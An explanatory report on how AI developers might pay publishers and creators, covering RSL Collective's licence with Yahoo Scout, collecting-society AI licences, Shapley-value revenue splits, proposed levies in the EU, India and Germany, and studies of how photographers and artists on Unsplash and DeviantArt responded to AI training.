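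The collective's first paying customer is Yahoo, which announced on November 12, 2026 that Scout, its AI search product, would take a licence. Yahoo pays for the use of members' content in Scout's answers, not for model training. The standard also has terms for model development, so the collective could sell training licences later.

Yahoo's decision is weak evidence that other developers will follow, because Yahoo was already a member. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content* lists it among the companies that joined at the 2025 launch, along with Reddit, People Inc., Medium and Quora. Yahoo also publishes news, so it may get back some of its fee when Scout uses Yahoo articles. No developer of a leading model had signed by the time of the Yahoo announcement.

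### What Yahoo pays and how the collective divides it

Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to everything in the collective. Leeds would not tell Digiday's Sara Guaglione (2026) the amount, but said it depends on "demand-side revenue", which presumably means what Scout earns from users and advertisers. He argued that basing the fee on revenue lets new companies in, since a startup with little revenue pays little. It also means the members' income will be small until Scout makes money.

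The consultancy Mather Economics estimated on the day of the launch that collective licences could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. If Scout earned $10m a year and paid at those rates, the pool would be $1.5m to $3.5m. Divided equally among 3,000 brands, it would give each $500 to $1,167. A brand that split its full share equally among 20 writers would pay each of them $25 to $58.

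The collective's head of partnerships, John Boyden, spoke of a much larger sum, a $100bn opportunity for publishers (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*). Mather's rates would raise $100bn a year only if AI companies together earned between $286bn and $667bn a year and all of them paid.

ILC divides the money under rules that give different weights to grounding (using an article to support or check an answer), retrieval, display and credit. In an example that Deck quotes, displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press might earn more than a fact check.

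The weight given to each type of use can matter more than the number of uses. Suppose Scout checks facts against a reference site 300 times and displays a news agency's work, with credit, 100 times. If every use counted the same, the reference site would get $750 of a $1,000 pool. If a credited display counted five times as much as a check, the site would get $375 and the agency $625. These weights are invented, but whoever sets the real ones has to decide how much an article is worth when readers never see it.

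Paying publishers more for credited use does not discourage Yahoo from naming its sources. Yahoo's fee does not depend on the number of credits, so an extra credit changes only how the pool is divided. If Yahoo paid a higher price for each credited use, it could save money by leaving names out. One objection to the rule is that a credited publisher may also gain visitors, while a publisher whose facts are used without a mention gets nothing beyond its smaller payment.

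### Who can join

Individual creators as well as companies can join RSL Collective. Membership is free and open to "publishers and creators", according to *Collective Representation for the Internet*, the organisation's website under its old name. A blogger who owns a site can therefore join and collect payment directly.

Most people who write online do not own the site they write on. Reddit joined ILC in 2025, and any share for its users' posts would go to Reddit. A staff reporter's articles are licensed through the newspaper. ILC's rules divide the money among members. What a publisher then pays its writers depends on the same contracts and union agreements as in a direct deal.

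Membership is non-exclusive, so People Inc. can belong to the collective and still license its magazines directly to OpenAI and Meta. This makes joining easy but weakens the collective, because a developer that has direct deals for the few archives it most wants may have little reason to pay for the rest.

However, leaving members free to license their own work has a legal advantage. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* warns of antitrust risk, since competitors who agree on a price can break the law. In 1979 the US Supreme Court refused to treat the blanket licences of ASCAP and BMI as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because composers could still license their songs individually. ILC's members can also license their work individually, though no court has considered its licence.

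### Licences from existing collecting societies

Collecting societies already have the members, bank details and distribution rules that ILC is still building. Three have introduced or announced AI licences, for quite different uses.

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells British schools and companies permission to copy from books, journals and magazines. In 2025 it announced a licence for training generative AI, meant for rightsholders who can't negotiate with developers themselves. *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid*, a news story preserved by News Sniffer, said the licence was expected that summer. It also reported that 81 percent of respondents to a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) would want to join a collective scheme if it could secure payment. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) still listed the licence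 as announced and named no buyer.

The CLA's structure is good for authors because it pays writers through ALCS and publishers through a separate body, so a publisher can't keep a writer's share to recoup an unearned advance. Under its general rules, ALCS (2024) gives a sole author the whole of the contributors' allocation for a work. How an AI fee would be split between authors and publishers matters more, but that figure does not seem to be public.

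The American Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) added AI rights to its annual licence for companies in July 2024. Publishers Weekly's *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI* describes the licence as covering internal use. A drug company could let its staff put licensed journal articles into an AI system, but OpenAI could not use this licence to train a public chatbot. In March 2025, CCC also announced a licence for training AI systems offered to outsiders. Many of CCC's payments go to publishers, who pay authors whatever their contracts require, which is nothing for most journal articles.

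In September 2025, the Swedish music society STIM launched a licence that lets startups train music generators on its members' songs in return for licence fees and a share of revenue. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm company whose customers generate songs. Licensees must use tracking software from Sureel to estimate which songs influenced an output. STIM represents songwriters and music publishers, so a developer that wants to train on recordings also needs permission from their owners.

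| | Covers | Price | Split between authors and publishers | AI money distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLA | Training generative AI on published text | Not public | Separate payments to each; AI split not public | No figure published |
| CCC | Companies' internal AI use | Part of an annual licence | Depends on publishing contracts | No separate figure published |
| STIM | Training on songs, and the music generated | Fees and a share of revenue; rates not public | AI split not public | No figure published |

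In 2024 the German music society GEMA proposed that music generators pay 30 percent of their net income, which is near the top of Mather's range for publishers. But a proposed tariff does not show what developers will agree to pay. A 2025 survey of EU governments, cited in the Wolters Kluwer article, found that collecting societies' licences for AI training were still rare.

### Three rules for dividing a pool

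Shutterstock divides payments by volume, which requires only a count of the works supplied. ILC and the AI search company ProRata divide them by recorded use, which requires a log from the AI product. ProRata applies this rule to the publishers' half of its revenue. Both rules are cheap to administer, but members can change what they produce to earn more under them. Paying by volume encourages members to upload more, and paying by recorded use encourages them to write pages that an AI system is likely to fetch, whether or not those pages contain anything new.

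Dividing payments according to estimated contribution is meant to pay each owner for what their work adds, but this is difficult because works overlap. Suppose a product built on A's content alone would be worth 60, one built on B's alone 50, and one built on both only 80, because A and B cover many of the same subjects. Paying each owner their stand-alone value would cost 110, which is 30 more than the combined product is worth.

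The Shapley value solves this by averaging what each owner adds over both orders of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 45 | 35 |

A gets 45 and B gets 35, which adds up to the pool of 80. Each gives up 15, half of the overlap of 30. The other rules could divide the same pool differently. If A supplied 100 articles and B 300, division by volume would give A 20 and B 60. If the product drew on A's work 600 times and B's 200 times, division by recorded use would give A 60 and B 20.

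The Shapley value can be gamed too. If C joins with an exact copy of B's archive, the product is still worth 80, but A now gets 40 and B and C get 20 each. An owner could therefore raise their income from 35 to 40, at A's expense, by registering the same archive under two names. A collective using this rule would have to check for copies, including AI rewrites of other members' articles.

Luo and colleagues leave overlap between creators' work out of their economic model by assuming that each creator adds a fixed amount to the AI's quality, whoever else contributes. If two creators add 0.4 and 0.2, payment by contribution gives them two-thirds and one-third of the pool, while an equal split gives them half each. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't hold for newspapers that report the same football match, because their articles overlap.

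### Applying the Shapley value to a trained model

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, proposes using Shapley values to divide revenue among copyright owners. The method values each group of owners by the logarithm of the probability that a model trained only on their work would produce a given output, such as a picture. The values of all possible groups determine each owner's Shapley value, and the owners share the revenue from the output in proportion to their Shapley values. In tests on small sets of paintings and logos, owners whose work resembled the output received larger shares.

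The method needs a model for every possible group of owners. Two owners have only four groups, including the empty one, but 20 owners have 1,048,576. For 3,000 owners, about the number of brands in ILC, the number of groups has 904 digits. Sampling reduces the number of models, but not enough. Training a model after each owner joins, in 100 random orders of 3,000 owners, would take 300,000 runs. Even at $1,000 a run, far less than a large model costs, this would cost $300m.

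Wang and other colleagues have estimated contributions during a single training run, based on how much each batch of data changes the model's errors. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a related idea, promoted by the startup Musical AI, of using such calculations to pay a royalty on every output. These estimates take much less computing, but a songwriter who received 40 cents would have no practical way to check the calculation.

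The calculation is much easier for an access licence. If an answer draws on five articles, there are 32 combinations of them, and the product can answer again with each combination without retraining. This would still take about 32 times as much computing as a single answer, so a collective might do it for a sample of answers and use the results to set its weights. ILC's weights for display and credit are a substitute for this measurement that takes less computing.

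*Dream machine* suggests another use for part of the money, modelled on a settlement won by James Petrillo, who led the American musicians' union in the 1940s. After a recording strike, record companies paid royalties into a union fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. A similar AI fund would support working artists as a group, so nobody would have to calculate what each song contributed. But an artist whose work was especially valuable to a model would not be paid more for it.

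### Samuelson's doubts about feasibility

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley and a prominent sceptic of collective licensing for AI training, assessed it in a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *At the boundary*, the editors' introduction to the issue (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), reports her finding that large publishers may manage to negotiate licences, but that transaction costs for individual authors are so high that a collective system is not feasible without some intervention.

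Samuelson (2025) gives her reasons in more detail in *Generative AI*, the slides of a November 2025 lecture. Developers train on work by anyone who has posted online, and often there is no record of who owns it. Old contracts also leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher holds the right. Outside music, the United States has few societies able to manage the payments. She thinks CCC is unlikely to have the rights at the scale developers need, and it does not hold the files, which are part of what developers pay publishers for. Nobody knows how much each work adds to a general model, and she expects that the cost of running the system would "swamp payouts".

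She also points to earlier failures. Under the proposed Google Books settlement, Google would have paid copyright owners $60 a book and 63 percent of its later revenue through a new registry, and could have sold access to every book whose owner had not opted out. A court rejected the settlement. The US Copyright Office then proposed a collective licence for digitised books, but most respondents opposed it.

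AI developers make a similar argument about cost. Meta told the Copyright Office that any fair royalty would be "incredibly small", according to the Copyright Alliance's *Generative AI Licensing Isn’t Just Possible, It’s Essential*. Matthew Sag, another law professor, argues that private deals and collective payment schemes cannot work at the scale of the internet.

Whether administrative costs exceed payouts depends mostly on how many people are paid. If developers paid $1bn a year to a billion people, each would get $1, less than it would cost to identify them. If the same money went to 500,000 professional authors, each would get $2,000, and a $20 administrative cost would take only 1 percent of that. The Anthropic settlement reserved about 1.2 percent of its fund for administration, although it had to find the owners of more than 480,000 books. It was helped by copyright registrations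 and by a payment set by the threat of damages. Samuelson's objection is therefore strong against a licence for the whole internet but much weaker against one for published books.

Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, replies that the market for AI licences is young and that owners and developers need time to experiment. Smith wrote from the News/Media Alliance, whose members want to sell licences, but the number of deals has since grown a great deal. Malone and Pasquale, in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era*, argue that AI companies' profits from creators' work make a compelling case for payment, whatever copyright law now says. Even if they are right, a voluntary collective would cost just as much to run.

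ILC answers some of Samuelson's points by licensing a narrower use. Yahoo can tell which pages Scout fetched and which site each came from, and it gets the content from the web, so the collective needs no files. Her worry that a duty to buy licences would shut out new companies is also weaker when the fee depends on revenue. But none of this helps an author whose book was used to train a model in 2023 and who has no website for Scout to fetch.

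The dispute also matters in court because, according to ProMarket, whether licensing is practical may affect whether unlicensed training is fair use. In the 1990s a US appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco for photocopying journal articles, partly because CCC already sold licences for such copying. Samuelson notes, though, that other courts have not treated an owner's willingness to license as proof that the user had to pay.

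A voluntary collective still has no way to make developers buy. Wolters Kluwer's article points out that small independent creators, who are the most exposed to competition from AI, are also the least likely to know about a scheme or have time to join it. The licensed catalogue is then incomplete, and a developer that buys it can still be sued by rightsholders who haven't joined, which lowers what it will pay members.

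## Proposals to make AI developers pay by law

A law could make unwilling developers pay in two ways. Under a levy, the developer owes money whether or not anyone has negotiated a licence. Under a statutory licence, the law permits the copying, and an official body usually sets the price.

European countries have used levies for other kinds of copying for decades. West Germany began charging makers of tape recorders in 1965, because people were recording music at home and composers could not collect payment from each of them. Most EU countries now collect a small charge on copying devices or blank storage, and collecting societies divide the money among authors, performers and publishers.

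### Open Future's levy on selling access to models

Open Future, a European think tank, proposed a levy for AI in November 2026. Its paper *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) starts from the European Commission's aims of helping creators earn more from AI and making copyrighted material easier for developers to get. These aims conflict because stricter opt-outs make data harder to obtain and broader copyright exceptions leave owners unpaid.

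Open Future argues that licensing can't resolve this conflict, however well the market works, because it can't cover most of the content that developers train on. The largest developers sign with the largest rightsholders, which leaves out individual creators and smaller developers. Kelly's log supports this point, since it lists 99 public deals, while training data comes from millions of websites. A single contract can cover the posts of hundreds of millions of people, as Reddit's do, but it doesn't pay them.

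Under the proposal, a company that commercially supplies access to an AI model in the EU would owe money if the model's training data included publicly available content. It would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. Open Future's summary does not give the percentage.

Open Future's plan would reach foreign developers by requiring payment when they sell access in the EU, regardless of where they trained the model. Copyright is territorial, so a company that copies European articles onto servers in Oregon can argue that European law does not apply to the copying. In GEMA's case against the song generator Suno, a Munich court applied US law to training in the United States, according to Germany's justice minister. Under the plan, an American developer would owe the same percentage on its French subscriptions as a French one, and would presumably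 keep owing it for a model trained in 2023 as long as it sold access.

Research would be exempt, as would developing and releasing open-source models. A company that published a model for free download would owe nothing, but a cloud provider that charged customers to use it would have to pay. A bank that ran the same model on its own servers would apparently owe nothing, since nobody had sold it access. Open Future lists the exact limits of the exemption for open models among the questions still to settle.

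Free products are also hard to cover. Google doesn't charge for the AI answers in its search engine, so it has no revenue from selling access to the model behind them. Open Future refers to "deemed model access", which presumably means treating such uses as if they were sales, but it has not settled what unit of use to count.

In return for paying, developers could train on any publicly available content without checking whether its owner had opted out. The scheme would exclude content behind a paywall or another access control, which owners could still license. Access licences like Yahoo's would also continue, because the proposal does not cover fetching content to answer a question.

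The fund would give most of its money to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to institutions that look after public content, such as libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Open Future has not settled the size of these shares. Open Future's *Beyond AI and copyright*, the 2025 paper on which the plan builds, also proposed financing publicly run AI systems, but the new summary leaves them out.

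Charging all commercial models also keeps creators' income from depending on one developer. Dutch publishers that supplied text for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, took no payment up front and will receive 50 percent of its licence revenue. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *GPT-NL respects copyright* calls this "50% of next to nothing" if the model can't compete. A small percentage of every developer's earnings would probably be worth more to the publishers.

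### The debate in the European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The AI Act requires developers to respect these opt-outs. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) notes that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on how to interpret the exception.

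In a resolution of March 10, 2026, the European Parliament said that these rules were not enough and asked for easier voluntary licensing, more transparency and fair payment. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* criticized the draft, written by the German conservative Axel Voss, for not specifying who should pay, on what basis, or who should receive the money. Parliament also appears to have opposed a "global licence" that would let developers train in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Open Future's plan is similar, except that the payment would rise with revenue.

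The resolution is not binding, because only the Commission can propose the legislation. In its reply, the Commission promised to explore measures to make licences easier to conclude, but it did not mention a levy. It then ran a consultation from September 29 to November 3, 2026, asking rightsholders, AI companies, collecting societies and others about the use of copyrighted content in AI.

National governments have pushed harder for payment. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration* reported in May that eight countries had raised the issue at a meeting of culture ministers. By November 20, fifteen wanted the Commission to propose legislation soon, including Germany, France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*. An EU law normally needs the support of at least fifteen governments representing at least 65 percent of the population.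 The fifteen asked for appropriate payment, which a better licensing market could also provide. On December 3, thirteen countries led by Germany asked for a revision of the law that would require AI companies to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026).

Even if the Commission agrees to a levy, creators will have to wait. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2027 the Commission plans to propose a legislative package that covers copyright. The 2019 copyright directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, a levy proposed in mid-2027 would take effect around early 2032.

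### Mistral's call for a levy

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, called in the *Financial Times* in March 2026 for a levy that his own company would have to pay. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, would pay a share of its revenue into a central fund and would no longer be liable for training on material accessible online. Licensing agreements could continue alongside the levy.

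Mistral has its own reasons to want a levy. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, Mensch argues that American and Chinese competitors train under permissive rules at home, while European developers face a fragmented legal environment. A levy on sales would charge all of them equally, and Mistral would gain legal protection for a small percentage of its revenue. Open Future consulted Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs on its own plan, but says it alone is responsible for the content.

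Mensch's fund would invest in new content and support Europe's cultural sectors, so it could give a grant to a film producer whose work no developer had used while giving nothing to an illustrator whose pictures were in the training data. Open Future instead proposes giving rightsholders a legal claim to payment.

Press reports disagree on the rate Mistral proposed. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* puts it at around 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue, while *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) gives 3 to 5 percent. Torregano reports that the French music society Sacem cautiously welcomed the idea but producers preferred voluntary licences. Producers who own valuable catalogues can reasonably expect to earn more from negotiating than from a common fund.

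### India's mandatory licence

An Indian government committee has proposed a licence for AI training that copyright owners could not refuse. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade formed the eight-member committee in April 2025 and published the first part of its working paper, subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment", on December 8, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The public had 30 days to comment.

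The law would give AI developers a blanket licence to train on all copyrighted content to which they have lawful access, without negotiating. According to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*, they would owe royalties only once they commercialised the resulting product. A government-appointed committee would set the revenue-based royalty rates, and a new central body made up of collecting societies and similar organisations would distribute the money.

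The committee rejected both sides' proposals. Technology companies wanted a broad exception for text and data mining, while creators favoured voluntary licensing, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). The committee argued that free use would weaken the incentive to create and eventually leave too little human-made work. It also thought the exception would leave smaller creators with little control or compensation, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. The committee's own scheme would compensate these creators without giving them more control.

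Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented from the proposal and compared mandatory royalties to a tax on innovation. The Indian think tank Takshashila (2026) also warned that the licence could stall innovation, and said it would fail the creators it was meant to protect. It prefers an exception with an opt-out for publicly accessible data, and commercial licences for private datasets. The EU already has roughly this system, which the European Parliament considers inadequate.

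Rightsholders' main objection is that they could not refuse to license their work, a point Bansal (2025) includes in the title of *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No Opt-Out*. An Indian newspaper that now hopes to sell its archive to one developer at a high price would have to accept the official rate from every developer. A novelist who wanted no part in AI could not keep their books out of training.

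Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper*, objects that the committee designed a remedy without establishing that training breaks existing Indian copyright law, and thinks the scheme would hurt content owners. If training is already lawful, the royalty is in effect a tax. A government could still reasonably tax AI companies to keep people writing and composing, but it would then have less reason to send all the money to copyright owners.

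The plan was still at an early stage when *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (Scaria, 2026) analysed it in May 2026. The committee had released only the first part of its paper by then.

### Germany's payment for what AI produces

Germany has proposed a different design for the whole EU. Providers would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work, such as text, music or video, even if no existing work is recognisable in it. The government set out the plan in its reply to the Commission's consultation, which the news agency dpa reported on November 27, 2026. The reply had not been published when Cornelißen described the plan the next day.

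Charging developers for their models' output avoids two problems that creators face in court. Creators must prove that a developer trained on their work, which they can usually do only if the model reproduces something recognisable, and a foreign country's law may govern the training. When a model generates a picture for a customer in Berlin, that happens in the EU wherever the model was trained. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben had already proposed a royalty on AI-generated content that would go to creators as a community, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* (2025).

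The money would go through collecting societies, and only to rightsholders who let developers train on their work without a separate fee. Owners who refused would get nothing from the pool but could still negotiate their own licences. Axel Springer would probably refuse and keep licensing its content to OpenAI, while a poet with no prospect of such a deal would do better to accept.

The government has not settled what counts as competing content. An advertising text clearly competes with a copywriter's work, but it is much less clear whether a list of software tests competes with anything. The government also concedes that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get in Europe.

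Germany's collecting societies would manage the money and deduct their costs from it. In November 2025, Robert Staats, who runs the writers' society VG Wort, outlined a similar payment as his personal opinion. In February 2026, GEMA called for a scheme that covered output. Cornelißen finds no proof that the government took the idea from the societies, but they have an obvious interest in it.

### What a 1 percent levy would pay

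Suppose a levy covers $10bn of AI developers' annual sales. A 1 percent levy would raise $100m a year, which is $100 each if divided equally among 1 million recipients, or $2 each among 50 million. The sales and recipient figures are invented, not taken from Open Future, Mistral or the Indian committee. The table adds the other rates that the press attributed to Mistral.

| Levy rate | Fund | Each of 1m recipients | Each of 50m recipients |
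|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100m | $100 | $2 |
| 1.5% | $150m | $150 | $3 |
| 3% | $300m | $300 | $6 |
| 5% | $500m | $500 | $10 |

A 1 percent levy on $10bn would raise $100m for everybody combined, about as much as News Corp alone can get in a year from OpenAI and Meta.

Creators would receive only part of the $100m fund. If 30 percent went to libraries, museums and similar institutions, $70m would remain. If collecting societies kept a tenth of that for their costs, $63m would remain. If publishers then took a third, authors would share $42m, which is $42 each for 1 million authors or 84 cents each for 50 million.

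Users would probably pay most of the levy, since a study for the European Parliament (2025) concludes that end users, not AI firms, largely bear the cost of copyright royalties. A 1 percent levy would add 20 cents to a $20 monthly chatbot subscription if the company passed on all of it. The study still favours a statutory licence at a rate set by a regulator, because this left society better off than the alternatives in most versions of its economic model. According to the study, relying on licensing markets alone could lead to high costs for clearing rights and too little training data.

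### Whether forum users and authors would see the money

In theory, Open Future's scheme could give Reddit's users a claim that the company might not have, because users own the copyright in their posts. But if Reddit requires a login to view its site, the login would probably count as an access control, which would take the posts out of the scheme and let Reddit keep selling them.

Even where posts remained public, hardly any forum users belong to a collecting society. VG Wort pays for some writing on websites, but generally only for texts of at least about 1,800 characters that reach a minimum number of readers, which excludes most comments. The part of Open Future's fund reserved for institutions could support a project such as Wikipedia, but not the volunteers who write it. It is unclear whether Stack Overflow would qualify, because its archive is open but the company is commercial.

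India's scheme offers forum users less. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the scheme remains tied to copyright, so the money would go to rightsholders and not to the wider range of people and institutions that produce public knowledge. A user who wrote 500 answers about plumbing would own the copyright in them, but would have to register to receive a payment that might be a few cents.

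Authors have a better chance against their publishers. Publishers often own an author's exclusive rights, but a law can create a right to payment that authors can't sign away, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Limitation-Based Remuneration Rights* (2025) points out. An academic who signed over the whole copyright in an article could then still be paid, whereas under normal journal terms they would get nothing from Wiley's licensing deals. Open Future likewise proposes a claim that its holder can't waive. Such a law would protect only the percentage it guarantees, so if it reserved 10 percent for authors, publishers could lawfully take the rest.

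The split of existing levies has already been disputed in court. VG Wort used to pass a fixed share of its levy income to publishers, which was half for academic works. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that it had no right to do this because the money belonged to the authors, and many publishers had to repay it. The 2019 directive then let countries give publishers a share again. German law now gives authors at least two-thirds unless the collecting society decides otherwise.

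### The cost of administration

A levy is cheap to collect, because a few dozen companies would pay a percentage of revenue they already track. Distributing the money is expensive, and Samuelson's objection to collective licences applies here too. If identifying and paying each recipient cost $5 a year, administration would use 5 percent of the $100m fund for 1 million recipients, but would cost $250m for 50 million. Any real fund would need a minimum payment, which would exclude most people who have ever posted online.

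The fund would also have to decide whose work counted. The AI Act doesn't require developers to list every work they used, but it does require summaries in which large developers must name the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped. The fund could use these summaries to decide how much should go to news, photography or music. The summaries would not identify the authors on any site, so the societies would still have to divide the money by other measures, such as book sales or the number of registered works.

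### Losing the right to refuse

Open Future's plan would end the opt-out that European owners now have for content on the open web. They could still keep their work out of training by restricting access to it, which is workable for a newspaper with subscribers but much less so for an illustrator who needs clients to find their pictures. India's committee would go further and let developers train on any work they can lawfully access, even if its owner objects. Only the German plan lets owners refuse while leaving their work online, but those who refuse lose their share of the pool.

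These schemes are weakest legally where they take away the right to refuse. Wolters Kluwer argues that a statutory licence leaves authors with only a claim for money. Under mandatory collective management without such a licence, the collecting society could still refuse a developer. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's interests.

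Payment can reduce the harm to authors, which is one reason levies on home copying have survived. But permission to copy almost everything is not a special case, even if developers pay for it. The second condition is also harder to meet as the licensing market grows, because selling training rights may now be a normal way to exploit a work. Open Future's exemption for paywalled content helps with this, since the owners most likely to sell a licence could still do so.

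The right to refuse has earned most individual creators little money. An illustrator can opt out under Article 4 today, but opting out pays nothing, and the illustrator can rarely check whether developers complied. A levy might pay that illustrator $42 a year for giving up a right that is hard to enforce. No plausible levy would be large enough to compensate someone who objects to having their work in a model at all.

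## What contributors do when their work is used or paid for

Even without a new law, photographers, artists and forum users can respond to AI training by uploading less, moving to another site or closing their accounts. If enough of them did, AI developers would lose part of what they train on, and would have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on copyright. Economists have measured the response on several art and photography sites, but almost always where the site used the work without paying contributors. Research on how payment would change the response is still mostly theoretical.

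### The Unsplash dataset

In the summer of 2020, the free photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon, Haese and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who had none.

Photographers ended up in the dataset almost by chance. Nobody applied, so it did not attract people who were unusually keen on AI, and Unsplash chose pictures apparently with little regard to who had taken them. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a 2026 article from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, adds that photographers in the dataset and those outside it behaved similarly before its release.

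Photographers with more pictures were more likely to have one picked. If the library held 2 million pictures, Unsplash took one in 80. A photographer with ten pictures would have had about a 12 percent chance of having at least one in the dataset, and a photographer with 200 about a 92 percent chance. The affected photographers were probably more active than the rest.

The useful comparison is therefore between the percentage changes in each group's uploads, not the number of uploads. Suppose unaffected photographers went from ten pictures a year to eight, a fall of a fifth. Affected photographers who used to upload 20 would then be expected to upload 16. If they uploaded only 9.6, the release reduced their uploads to 40 percent below the expected number. Anything that changed both groups' uploads by the same proportion, such as the pandemic or the sale to Getty, would not affect this result.

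### How the photographers responded

Affected photographers uploaded 37 to 40 percent fewer new pictures than they otherwise would have, according to the May 2025 version of the paper by Peukert and colleagues. They were only about one percentage point more likely to leave Unsplash. Most of the loss came from people who kept their accounts but uploaded less.

Contributors were slightly less likely to take down pictures that Unsplash had released than other pictures, perhaps because deleting a picture would not have removed it from the copies that companies already had.

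Professionals cut back more than amateurs. Photographers with one picture in the dataset uploaded 22 percent fewer new pictures, while those with several uploaded 45 percent fewer. Some of that gap may have little to do with the dataset, because those with several pictures in it were mostly prolific photographers, who may already have cared more about their rights.

The decline grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion let the public generate pictures from text descriptions. Competition from image generators can't explain this on its own, because unaffected photographers faced the same generators. The most likely explanation is that photographers who learned that Unsplash had given their work to AI developers did not want to supply more. But nobody asked them why, and some may never have found out. If so, those who did must have cut back by more than 40 percent.

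Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, and their activity there did not change significantly. They seem to have kept taking pictures but held more of them back from Unsplash, without moving their uploads to Instagram.

The pictures contributors uploaded changed less in kind than in number. Esade reports that over three years the release made new pictures on Unsplash about 4 percent less varied and 2.5 percent more repetitive. These are the most recent figures. Earlier versions of the study differ, and the May 2025 version found the average upload 5 percent less varied and between 14 and 28 percent less novel. The difference could come from a change of method, or from measuring individual uploads in one version and all new pictures together in the other. The loss of variety looks modest in both versions, but the estimate of novelty isn't settled.

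### What the Unsplash study leaves open about payment

Affected photographers were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, the site's subscription service, which pays contributors and bars the use of their pictures for AI training. Of all the results, this one comes closest to a test of payment, but it doesn't show whether photographers joined for the money or for the protection. Esade doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be, for example, 3 percent and 1 percent.

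Unsplash paid nothing for the pictures it released, so the study measures how much supply falls when a site uses work for free, not whether payment would bring the uploads back. A very small payment might not, and it could even reduce uploads further. In an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, students collecting for charity raised more when they were paid nothing than when they were offered 1 percent of the proceeds. People who give their work away partly out of goodwill may also be insulted by a very small payment. At the median rate that Robert Kneschke found for Shutterstock's fund in 2023, a contributor with 200 pictures would have received $1.38.

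Shutterstock could use its own records to test whether even small payments prevent a decline in uploads like the one at Unsplash. It knows which contributors had pictures in its datasets, what each received and what each uploaded afterwards. If paid contributors kept uploading at the same rate as contributors outside the datasets, that would be good evidence that the payments prevent a decline. Shutterstock does not seem to have published such a comparison.

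### DeviantArt and the sites that took sides

On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt, one of the largest sites where artists show and sell their work, launched an image generator called DreamUp. The site opted every artwork it hosted into AI training by default. Artists protested, and two days later DeviantArt switched the default to opted out.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, followed 6,835 artists whose work DeviantArt had featured on its daily page. Digital artists, who draw on tablets or in Photoshop, had more to fear from an image generator than people who make jewellery, dolls or woodwork, so Lin used the craft makers as the comparison group. Lin left out anyone who used AI. After DeviantArt launched its image generator, DreamUp, digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works a month than would be expected from the comparison group.

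This is weaker evidence about training than the Unsplash study. Digital artists were more exposed to every image generator, and Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had all opened to the public in the four months before DreamUp. Some of the 21 percent may reflect fear of competition or pessimism about making a living from drawing. Lin's best evidence against this is that 1,467 of the artists also posted on Instagram, and the digital artists among them did not post less there. Artists who were discouraged in general would presumably have posted less on both sites.

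The 21 percent could also be too low. Lin studied artists who stayed active throughout, so the estimate leaves out people who closed their accounts in protest, as many did that November.

The artists also did not hold back their best work from DeviantArt. Pieces they posted on both sites still got more likes and comments on Instagram than pieces they posted only on Instagram, by about the same margin as before. A developer training on DeviantArt would have had fewer human-made pictures to use, but their quality would not have been noticeably lower.

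The site would also have had more pictures from people using AI. About 11 percent of the artists in the wider sample had adopted it, and those already on the site raised their output by 55 to 60 percent. If everyone had posted equally before, and the other 89 percent all cut back by 21 percent, total posts would have fallen by about 12 percent. About a fifth of the remaining posts would have come from artists who use AI. A site that tracked only its total uploads could easily miss much of the loss of human work.

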